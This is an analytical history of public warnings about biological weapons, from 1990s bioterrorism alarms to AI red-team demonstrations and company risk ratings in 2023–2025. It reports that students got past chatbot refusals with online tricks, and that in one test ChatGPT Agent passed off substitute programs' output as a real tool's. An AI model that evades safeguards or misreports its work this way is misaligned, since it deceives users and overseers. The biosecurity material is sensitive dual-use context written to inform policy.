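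The attacks led to most of the spending, but the earlier warnings had more influence on what the money bought, because officials under pressure could expand existing plans. In 2000 the government had ordered about 40 million doses of a new vaccine against smallpox, the disease later used in the Dark Winter exercise. After the anthrax letters, it increased its orders until there would be enough for everyone in the country. The national stockpile also supplied antibiotics to people who might have been exposed to the letters. This is probably the clearest benefit of the Clinton-era warnings, since the antibiotics were available only because officials had bought them before the attack.

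The same haste had drawbacks. Some experienced specialists told Vanity Fair that the government was spending more than a billion dollars on the anthrax incidents while neglecting the ability to detect a wider range of outbreaks. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar who had doubted since the mid-1990s that the threat was immediate, objected to the exercises. According to Pearson's review of his work, he thought recent ones had used only the most extreme and least likely consequences of worst-case scenarios. Such exercises can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much vaccine to buy.

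### Al-Zawahiri's message

The best-known evidence that a warning can attract an attacker comes from a computer that Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal bought in Kabul in late 2001. He needed to replace his own and paid $1,100 for two. ArtsJournal (2004) recounts that thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one, which contained nearly a thousand documents. Much of the material was office business, such as a complaint to a subordinate about an unexplained $756 phone bill, reproduced in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004).

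On 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri sent a message about biological weapons to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Cullison published it in September 2004 in *Inside al-Qaeda's Hard Drive*, an article for The Atlantic. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the American military academy, quotes it at length. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on the subject and listed what he had learned. He wrote that despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent public worries that they were simple to make.

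Al-Zawahiri's statement is as direct an admission of an attention hazard as we are likely to get, and people who advise caution rely on it heavily. Bakerlee and Alexanian use it as their first example of harm, and say that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons and began pursuing them only because of the enemy's concern. Lewis and colleagues state as a fact that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme. But in the passage they rely on, al-Zawahiri explained how the group had become aware of the weapons, not why it decided to pursue them.

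There are other plausible reasons for al-Qaeda's interest in these weapons. Bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for them. Harmouch (2026) traces the group's work to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, thought that the Tokyo subway attack had first aroused its interest. Al-Zawahiri also mentioned an earlier discussion with Atef about how to proceed in his message, so they had begun thinking about this before he wrote.

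This is all consistent with what he wrote about the enemy. A group that already wanted to kill large numbers of people might have learned from American officials which weapon seemed cheap and easy, so the warnings may have directed that ambition. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests, only as a possibility, that Cohen's television appearance was the source. It cites Leitenberg's allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was found in Afghanistan. If true, this would connect a single broadcast with the programme.

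The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, a former Malaysian army officer with a bachelor's degree, was working in a laboratory in Kandahar when the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. If al-Zawahiri believed that these weapons were simple to make, the same exaggeration that Wright criticises in American officials had misled him. That exaggeration may even have wasted some of al-Qaeda's time, although it would be a poor security policy.

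Former intelligence officials considered the programme more serious. Tenet wrote in his memoir, excerpted in Scoop, that al-Qaeda "spared no effort" to obtain biological weapons. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen described a sophisticated project with al-Zawahiri personally in charge. According to the Deccan Herald, he claimed that al-Qaeda had obtained a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001 but apparently had not managed to turn them into a weapon.

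The two accounts conflict over the strains. The Combating Terrorism Center article draws on captured letters and on interviews with members of the intelligence service that questioned the first scientist. Outsiders cannot check any secret intelligence the former officials had seen. A US government commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first thought. Al-Qaeda seems to have achieved little, but that does not mean it could never have achieved more. Everyone agrees that it had no usable weapon when the invasion began.

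Historians have very little else to compare the message with. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* notes that open sources contain almost nothing about the group's internal debates on these weapons, apart from a manuscript by a man who was supposedly on its ruling council. MEMRI, an organisation that translates Middle Eastern media, reports that a Saudi newspaper in London also gained access to al-Zawahiri's computer. This makes it more likely that the files were genuine, but it does not show that al-Zawahiri was right about where al-Qaeda got the idea.

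### The attempt to censor two influenza papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The United States government had funded the research. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

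In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the American government, asked the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise, and the government had no ready way to send the full papers to all the scientists with a good reason to see them. Meanwhile the Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before submitting a revised version.

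The case for redaction weakened over the next three months. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The two teams revised their papers, and Fouchier made clear that his virus was less deadly than early press reports had implied. At the end of March the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable someone to cause harm, and that the findings could help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in natural viruses. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

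This was a very late test of censorship, because Fouchier had announced his result before the board gave any advice. Newspaper readers around the world then learned from the dispute which two papers experts considered especially dangerous. Lewis and colleagues warn that public condemnation of this kind can also reward scientists who want notoriety or citations. One of the papers is now so well known that Bakerlee and Alexanian include it in a list of topics that newcomers can safely discuss. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper. A quiet review before the experiments began would have given the board a better chance of limiting the details, but it would also have excluded many of the scientists who eventually persuaded the board to change its mind.

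The dispute changed policy. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012 that lasted about a year. The same week the board reversed its advice, the American government told agencies to check whether research they funded could be misused, and in 2013 it added a special review for proposals to do this sort of work on H5N1. These rules match the controversy so closely that the connection is hard to doubt. A broader pause in funding in 2014 is harder to attribute to the dispute, because it also followed several accidents at government laboratories.

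The general American policy applied only to certain types of experiment on listed organisms, and Lewis and colleagues point out that hazardous work could easily fall outside the list.

### Horsepox

The government had much less control over the horsepox experiment. David Evans's team at the University of Alberta built the virus from synthetic DNA, with funding from an American drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine. Horsepox is not thought to be a serious danger to people, but it is related to more dangerous viruses, including smallpox. Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the work in late 2016, and Science magazine reported it in July 2017, six months before the scientific paper appeared.

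Evans said the world needed to accept that this could be done and work out how to deal with it. Some critics who thought the experiment should never have happened also publicised the result and explained its significance, though for a different purpose. They could reasonably say that the news was already out. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, used the result in 2017 to argue for stronger international safeguards, including DNA-synthesis screening.

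But the policy response was slow. American screening guidance dated from 2010 and was voluntary. The health department did not finish revising it until October 2023, more than six years after the news report. By then there had been a pandemic, DNA had become cheaper, and officials had begun to worry about AI, so it is hard to credit horsepox with more than a small part of the change. The influenza dispute had produced rules within months because the American government was paying for the research and could attach conditions to its money. It could not do that with a privately funded experiment in Canada.

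In 2006, before the horsepox work, journalists publicly demonstrated weak controls on synthetic DNA by ordering fragments of a viral genome. The American guidance followed four years later. Bakerlee and Alexanian think the 2006 publicity probably did more good than harm. The horsepox publicity is harder to defend on the same grounds, because the safeguards its advocates wanted took much longer to arrive.

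### What is missing from the record

According to Pearson, the American government maintained that the culprit behind the anthrax letters was probably someone closely connected to its own biodefence programme, who would have known about biological weapons from work rather than from the news. The letters led the government to fund much more research on dangerous organisms, which gave more people the same sort of access. This risk came from the policy response and would have existed even if no warning had ever inspired anyone.

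Hoaxes may be a more common result of publicity than attacks. Clinton said in his 1999 interview that there had been more than a dozen false alarms about anthrax in California in the previous month. Wright cites a study of 269 alleged cases involving biological agents in the twentieth century. Researchers found only five in which terrorists had used or tried to use such an agent, while 113 were hard to classify but mostly hoaxes. A hoax works only if people already fear the weapon, so the warnings plausibly encouraged some hoaxes, though timing alone cannot prove it.

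The record of real attackers is too small to support any estimate of the risk. Al-Zawahiri's message survived because thieves stole a computer and happened to sell it to a reporter. Other groups may have heard the same warnings and left no trace. Nobody knows how many people with bad intentions watched Cohen's broadcast, so nobody can calculate what proportion of them acted on it.

Silence would have left even less evidence. If Cohen had kept the sugar off television, al-Zawahiri might have found the same idea in his book, or he might never have looked for the book. Historians could not tell which, because an idea that never occurred to him would have left no messages. Harm caused by silence would be almost as hard to trace. Without the warnings of the 1990s, there might have been no stockpile of antibiotics in October 2001. Investigators would have noticed the shortage, but they would have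 had trouble linking it to experts' decision years earlier to say nothing in public.

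## Demonstrations for officials, 2022 to 2023

When William Cohen held up his bag of sugar in 1997, viewers had to take his word for how many people the same weight of a biological agent would kill. People who warned about AI could run the software and show officials the results. Three of their demonstrations became especially well known: a drug company's list of poisonous chemicals in 2022, a classroom exercise with chatbots in 2023, and a box of test tubes that a scientist took to the White House the same year.

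### A drug company looks for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in North Carolina, uses AI to search for new medicines. In 2020, the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against chemical and biological weapons, invited the firm to speak at a conference on these weapons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The institute wanted to hear how drug-discovery software might be misused. The firm's scientists later wrote that they had never considered this before.

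The firm's software generates molecules and predicts how each would behave in the body. It normally penalizes molecules that it predicts would be toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, the firm's chief executive, had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 that met their threshold, including several known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be deadlier. The team did not make or test any of them and decided against narrowing the list by computer.

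Some of the new molecules might be much less toxic than predicted, or very hard to make. They were also chemicals, so the experiment was weak evidence about AI and pathogens. But the conference covered both chemical and biological weapons, and later discussions often grouped the two together.

Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described the work in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2022. Co-author Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, told Scientific American that it could be a useful starting point for policy. The paper omitted details of the method that the journal's reviewers could see. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides about the episode, Ekins recalls that the Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut details that the authors had thought safe to include.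 After this five-month process, the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors.

These cuts dealt with the data hazard but not the idea hazard, because the paper was meant to tell people that such software could be used to look for poisons.

The paper certainly reached officials. Ekins lists contact with the White House science office and the National Security Council in the month of publication, followed by a talk to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty invited him to a workshop, the FBI telephoned him, and more than a dozen news organisations covered the story. In July 2024 he was still explaining the paper to American officials, at a federal seminar called *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*. It is much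 less clear what officials did about the warning. Ekins and his co-authors had suggested controls such as waiting lists, which would let developers check people's credentials before giving them access to sensitive models or data.

Critics doubted that the experiment justified new rules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that things that seem possible in theory have often failed in practice, and that regulation could be premature without better evidence. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the spectre of AI-designed chemical weapons "unreasonable" and said that the world already had enough such weapons.

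The authors were themselves uneasy, and wrote in the paper that they had "crossed a grey moral boundary". Ekins says in his slides that publication got more people to engage with the problem, but he asks whether the paper should have been published at all. He also worries that politicians could use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

### An hour with chatbots at MIT

The next demonstration required no specialist software. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer who has warned for years about the misuse of synthetic biology, conceived the exercise.

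Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, while people with graduate training in science did not take part. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard and several other chatbots. They had an hour to get the chatbots to guide them through choosing, designing and acquiring something that could cause a pandemic, then reported what they found.

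The chatbots suggested four pathogens, pointed the students to published laboratory methods and gave advice about obtaining materials. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online, and the third met no refusals.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Later in the paper, they qualified this by writing that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this mainly to a lack of publicly known agents that would do it, and less to the chatbots' limits. They described the work as a classroom exercise and not a rigorous experiment, with no detailed records of the conversations, so readers could not check how often the chatbots had been wrong.

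The largest gap was that no group used only the internet. If a fourth group had spent the hour with a search engine and found the same material, the uplift would have been zero, even though the chatbots' answers would have looked just as alarming. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it even harder to tell how much the chatbots contributed. And they were not typical beginners, because they had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics during the course.

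The answers could still have been harmful. The exercise was good evidence that chatbot safeguards were weak in 2023, because a single conversation is enough to show that a chatbot answers something it should refuse. But it provided little evidence about how much more dangerous chatbots had made anyone.

The paper judged the risk of publishing tolerable because the pathogens that a non-expert might be able to obtain were unlikely to cause a pandemic, even if someone released one on purpose. It said that one of the four would certainly cause a pandemic, but that non-scientists could not make it. That reasoning does not cover the paper's description of weak points in existing controls, which was more detailed than a legislator would need. Urbina and his co-authors had been stricter about what they left out.

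Soice and colleagues made specific requests, which many later warnings lacked. They wanted independent experts to test any model larger than GPT-3 before its public release, and they wanted every order for synthetic DNA screened, including work done by contract laboratories. They also proposed that developers remove the most dangerous publications from chatbots' training data. Their preliminary estimate was that this would exclude less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research. They acknowledged that it would make the models less useful to scientists in the affected fields.

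### The test tubes

The third demonstration was private. In 2023 a scientist brought a small box of a dozen test tubes to a White House meeting on biological risks. The tubes held the unassembled ingredients of a dangerous pathogen, and a chatbot had explained which ones to obtain. Public accounts differ on which chatbot it was and who had asked it.

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) names the visitor as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, and reports that an AI chatbot, which it does not identify, had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson (2026) tell much the same story in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, published in TIME. In the version published by RAND, Casagrande said that the chatbot had also offered advice on planning an attack. They place the meeting in the Eisenhower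 Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing.

According to the New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, put the pieces into test tubes and packed the box, and an unnamed colleague took it to the meeting.

At least one other writer has credited Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but may have confused this with other work. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, tested Claude for biological risks during 2023, and he told Semafor that November how capable he had found it and other models. The planning advice in the TIME commentary could also come from those tests, since he described similar results from them in a public statement that December. He did not mention the test tubes in the statement, but he said it covered only what he could share publicly.

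The accounts are consistent if Esvelt used ChatGPT to prepare the box and Casagrande carried it. The New York Times account is the most specific about who did what, so it is probably the best guide, and Bloomberg's phrase "given him the recipe" may just be a loose summary. But without the original conversation, outsiders can't confirm this or check how much of the chatbot's answer was right. Whether the chatbot was ChatGPT or Claude matters to anyone who wants the fault fixed, because only the company that made it, OpenAI or Anthropic, could have changed it.

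In every version, an expert asked the questions. Esvelt and Casagrande could both have recognised a wrong answer, and a geneticist at MIT may be able to obtain materials that a stranger could not. The box was therefore weak evidence of what a beginner could do. Its ingredients were also still in separate tubes, so it left out the laboratory work that a beginner would have found hardest. The demonstrations were much more memorable than a memo, but they did not show officials how AI compared with the internet.

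The briefing was easier to defend than the MIT paper as a way of handling dangerous information, because only a small number of officials saw the box and they could act on what they learned. The image reached a wide audience only later. By the time Bloomberg described it in August 2024, the Biden administration had already made its main decisions about AI and biological weapons.

### Amodei's testimony and the executive order

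On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about AI-enabled biological threats in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He told the senators that some steps in making biological weapons required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. Fox News reported that he based his concern on a six-month study with biosecurity experts and thought AI might enable bad actors to carry out attacks within a few years.

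Amodei described the danger as medium-term and said its combination of imminence and severity was especially alarming, according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). He recommended securing AI supply chains, testing the most powerful systems and providing government money to support the testing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023).

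The hearing immediately affected what politicians said. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported concern from both Democrats and Republicans. But senators had to rely on Amodei's account of a study whose details were not public, and his company sold the kind of product he was warning about.

Casagrande's December statement to a Senate forum, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), helps to explain where the study came from. He said that Anthropic had first approached the firm to red-team its models, and that the firm had been working with AI developers since February. That was about six months before Amodei testified, so the two men were probably describing some of the same work, though a senator who heard both might have counted them as independent witnesses.

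Gryphon's specialists had asked the models several dozen questions about the steps to a biological weapon, at least ten times each because the answers varied. The models made many mistakes but answered almost every question accurately at least once. Casagrande's more important result was that versions imitating models from several months or a year earlier did significantly worse in a further test, which put more than a dozen questions to the models 10,000 times. From this trend he expected that the next generation would make fewer errors, and that models capable of helping an attacker might arrive within a year. He also admitted that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison with conventional sources to establish how much the models helped.

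President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three months after Amodei's testimony and five weeks before Casagrande's statement. The main biological provisions of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) were these:

- Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models had to give the government their red-teaming results, including any tests of whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.
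- Reporting requirements applied to a model trained mainly on biological sequences once its training used more than 10^23 computing operations. For other models the threshold was 10^26, a thousand times higher.
- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with a particular focus on biological ones, and was to recommend rules for the president to consider.
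- The Department of Defense had to commission the National Academies to study how AI could increase biological risks and how it could reduce them.
- The White House science office had 180 days to establish a framework for DNA-synthesis screening. Agencies that funded life-science research would then require researchers to buy from sellers that followed it.

Most of this called for information, studies and standards. The screening provision had the most direct effect on anyone trying to obtain materials, but it applied through conditions on federal funding, so it did not bind every seller. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that President Trump later revoked the order and cast doubt on the screening policy that followed from it.

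### How much did the demonstrations contribute?

The order's text is the clearest evidence that warnings influenced it. The drafters justified the screening measures partly on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the risk of people misusing synthetic DNA. Concern about AI was therefore one reason for the policy, but the text does not show where that concern came from. The biological provisions do not mention the drug company's paper, the MIT exercise or the test tubes.

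There is some outside evidence that the MIT exercise raised policymakers' awareness. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the journal Science ran a news story about the exercise and many other reports followed, which helped make policymakers "at the highest levels" aware of the issue. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then warned about AI and biological weapons ahead of the AI safety summit he hosted in November 2023, and leaders at the summit made similar points in their declaration. Lentzos knows the field well and had co-written the drug company's paper, but she and her colleagues claim only that the reports raised awareness. They say the executive order came "around the same time" but do not attribute it to the reports.

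Soice and colleagues had asked for universal DNA-synthesis screening, and the order moved towards it. However, the idea was older than their classroom exercise. They wrote that specialists had understood the importance of such screening since 2006, and the health department was already revising its screening guidance before the order appeared. AI probably gave officials a new reason to adopt the proposal.

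The requirement to report red-teaming results resembles what Amodei had asked for in July and the first request in the MIT paper, although the order did not make companies wait for independent approval before releasing a model. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had also called for regulation of models that could help create new biological agents. Because several people had made similar requests, the provision can't be attributed to any one of them.

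The stricter threshold for models trained on biological sequences is even less connected to the three demonstrations, since two concerned chatbots and the third used a chemical model. The threshold more likely reflected separate advice about biological design tools.

Hersman and Nelson write that the test tubes sent a "powerful message" to security officials. That may be true, and the timing is consistent with it, but only a record of what those officials decided afterwards could show that the test tubes changed anything. Private briefings are less likely than public hearings to leave such a record, so their influence may be larger than it looks.

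### The comparisons of early 2024

Within three months of the order, two studies compared chatbots with the internet, which the earlier demonstrations had not done. The first was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024). The researchers recruited 15 teams of three to play attackers and asked each team to write a plan for one of four invented scenarios. According to Walsh (2024), who reviewed the evidence in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, every team could use the internet. Two teams in each scenario, eight in all, also had a chatbot, and the two used different chatbots.

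Experts then scored how likely the plans were to work. The teams with chatbots did no better, and DailyAI reported that their plans were marginally less viable. None of the plans was good enough to work. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* quotes the finding that they all scored "somewhere between being untenable and problematic". It also points out, as the RAND researchers had acknowledged, that with so few teams the result depends heavily on who happened to be in each one.

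Casagrande, whose firm worked with RAND on the study, had given senators a preliminary version in December. He said teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but there was no significant difference on the scientific side. Both statements could be correct, since good logistics would not make up for bad science. But a senator who heard the first statement in December and saw the headlines in January could easily have thought RAND had reversed itself.

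RAND added to the confusion by claiming in its announcement that the current generation of language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by people outside governments. Walsh objected that this might overstate the result, because the study measured only whether people could produce a plan. It could not show whether a chatbot would help them in the laboratory.

OpenAI published the second study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on 31 January 2024. The trial involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, used only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a weapon, in sessions of up to five hours. Specialists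 marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the full list of tasks and the marking scheme.

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them, but this does not show that GPT-4 had no effect. Each comparison was between about 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without it, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial this small could detect only very large differences. It interpreted the results as "at most a mild uplift".

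The larger gains for biologists are weak evidence against the warnings about beginners, because the biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used one with the usual safeguards. The gap could come from the participants' knowledge, the safeguards or both. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so the trial revealed little about people with no background in biology.

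When OpenAI looked at the trial participants' search histories, it found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected. This supported the sceptics, because a chatbot has less room to improve on ordinary search if search already works well.

Gryphon Scientific, which had helped to test Anthropic's models and worked with RAND, also wrote the tasks and marking scheme for this OpenAI study. Few organisations had the expertise, but using the same firm meant that a mistake in its view of what an attacker needs could have affected nearly all the evidence officials were relying on.

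### Had officials acted too soon?

Critics used the new results to argue that the alarm was premature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies and found that only the MIT exercise lacked an internet comparison. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but without enough detail to judge whether it was significant. The review concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. It also described how media reports featuring chief executives and other influential figures had shaped public discussion and then policy, citing the executive order as an example.

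Peppin and colleagues cited a similar judgement from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up to advise it. In January 2024 the commission found that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon, because they provided no information that wasn't already on the internet. This was nearly the opposite of what Amodei had told legislators six months earlier.

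Several people who wrote the review worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop language models and, like Anthropic, had a commercial interest in how governments regulated them. But the review's criticism of the studies is easy to verify and mostly fair. Its claim that current models posed no immediate risk is weaker because it relies on a lack of evidence, and small studies that found no significant effect could have missed a moderate one. More usefully, it recommended that researchers examine every step between an idea and an attack, and pay more attention to models built specifically for biology.

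*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*, from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, went further and accused experts of reversing themselves. It argued that policymakers should learn not to regulate prematurely. Its examples of early alarm included Altman's call for regulation and Amodei's testimony that, without more guardrails, AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large attack. It then cited the RAND and OpenAI studies as the more sober view.

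But Amodei had been predicting what AI would do in the next few years, and the studies tested the models that existed at the time, so they could not refute his forecast, though it could still turn out to be wrong. ITIF was more persuasive in objecting to proposals to ban open-source language models, which anyone can download and adapt. A ban based on the MIT exercise would have given up a great deal on the evidence of a few conversations. The executive order's biological provisions contained no such ban. Studies and reporting requirements are a more reasonable response to uncertain evidence, because officials can revise them when better evidence arrives.

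CSET's objection that attention to AI can distract from older gaps applies most to the order's reports on red-teaming, which do nothing about a person who uses a textbook. It applies less to the screening requirement, because screening helps no matter how the buyer learned what to order. CSET itself gave that requirement as an example of a useful barrier. It also wanted clearer rules on risky biological research, and policies aimed at specific combinations of users and tools, since a measure that stops a beginner with a chatbot may do little to stop a trained scientist with a design tool.

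Lentzos and colleagues were also concerned about the tone of the warnings. They wrote that hype rarely helps anyone manage a risk, and that claims of cheap and easy weapons distort the threat, because living organisms are unpredictable and handling them takes long trial and error. Lentzos had helped write the paper on toxic molecules two years earlier, so she took the danger seriously. She and her co-authors wanted governments or an expert body to assess AI in a more structured way, alongside the other factors that affect whether a group chooses biological weapons and succeeds in making them.

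The people who had raised the alarm replied that the tests were measuring a risk that was still changing. In his December statement, Casagrande had already argued that a study one year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that one a year later might come too late. He also suggested that some participants in the RAND study had not known how to get good answers from a chatbot, a problem that would shrink as people gained experience. Christopher Mouton, who led the study, agreed that later models might be able to fill the gaps. Anthropic argued, on a page about the Frontier Red Team that tests its models for serious dangers, that the models' biological knowledge had grown as they improved, although they could not yet do expert-level science by themselves.

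On this point, those who gave the warnings were largely right, because later tests have superseded the 2024 results. The New York Times describes one in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. It also cites research in which chatbots taught beginners some laboratory skills but did not help much with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. The newer results do not make the MIT exercise a better experiment. When Biden signed the executive order, nobody had published a test of whether chatbots helped an attacker more than a search engine did, so officials who acted on the demonstrations were relying on a forecast.

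## AI companies' own public warnings, 2025 to 2026

Most of the early demonstrations came from scientists who had no control over the chatbots they were testing. From 2025, the companies that made the chatbots published their own warnings, usually on the day they released a new model. A company would say that its product might help someone make a biological weapon, but still release it to the public because it believed its safeguards were good enough.

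### How a risk rating reaches the public

The company first sets a threshold, a level of ability at which a model would need extra protection. Before a release, its staff and outside specialists test the model, often using a version that never refuses, to see what it could do without safeguards. The company then decides whether to treat the model as having reached the threshold and applies the safeguards its rules require. It describes the tests in a system card, a technical document released with the model, and journalists report on it within a day or two.

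The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such rules in 2025. Most of the rules are voluntary, so the same company usually sets the threshold, organises the tests and judges the result.

Doubt alone can be enough for a company to activate safeguards, which is easy to miss in a headline. The company may have found that its model is dangerous, or it may not have finished checking. The precaution is sensible either way, but the public learns very different things about the model in each case.

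### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required them if a model's usefulness for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons reached a set level, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below that level. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might relax them if further tests were reassuring. It had decided that its previous model did not need them, but warned that later ones might. Anthropic's other new model, the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, kept the older, lighter protections, according to the system card for both models.

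The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that read questions and answers as they appear and block a narrow class of them. Anthropic wanted to stop people from getting long, connected help with a weapon, and did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up. It also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One of these limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit, and staff might notice.

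Anthropic expected people to find new ways around the safeguards and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. The full report on the decision, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), described only an increasing risk that Anthropic's coming models would meet the threshold. Both documents made it clear that activating the protections was a precaution.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

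Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its user. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as "High" in biology and chemistry, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the product could do this. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the company thought that several small improvements could together carry a model across it.

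The test results could support either an alarming story or a reassuring one.

| Test | Human comparison | Result for ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | Average human score of 40% | Above the average, but so was the much older GPT-4o |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory methods | Median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates | Best of the models tested, but below the median scientist |
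| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a scientist who outscored 80% of the others; 80% for the experts' consensus answers | Above the first figure and below the second |
| 10 very hard biology questions chosen because an earlier model, o3, usually failed them | None given | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already had laboratory experience, but that an undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement. The model also gave wrong details that could lead a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. In a separate test by SecureBio, an organisation that assesses AI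 for biological risks, the agent failed to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's own.

Fortune (2025) reported that the rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had said it could not establish. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that the company had "officially classified" it as a high bio-risk tool. Both stories presented a precautionary rating as a finding. They could also lead readers to think the rating described the product as sold, although OpenAI had rated the model's underlying ability and switched on extra safeguards in response.

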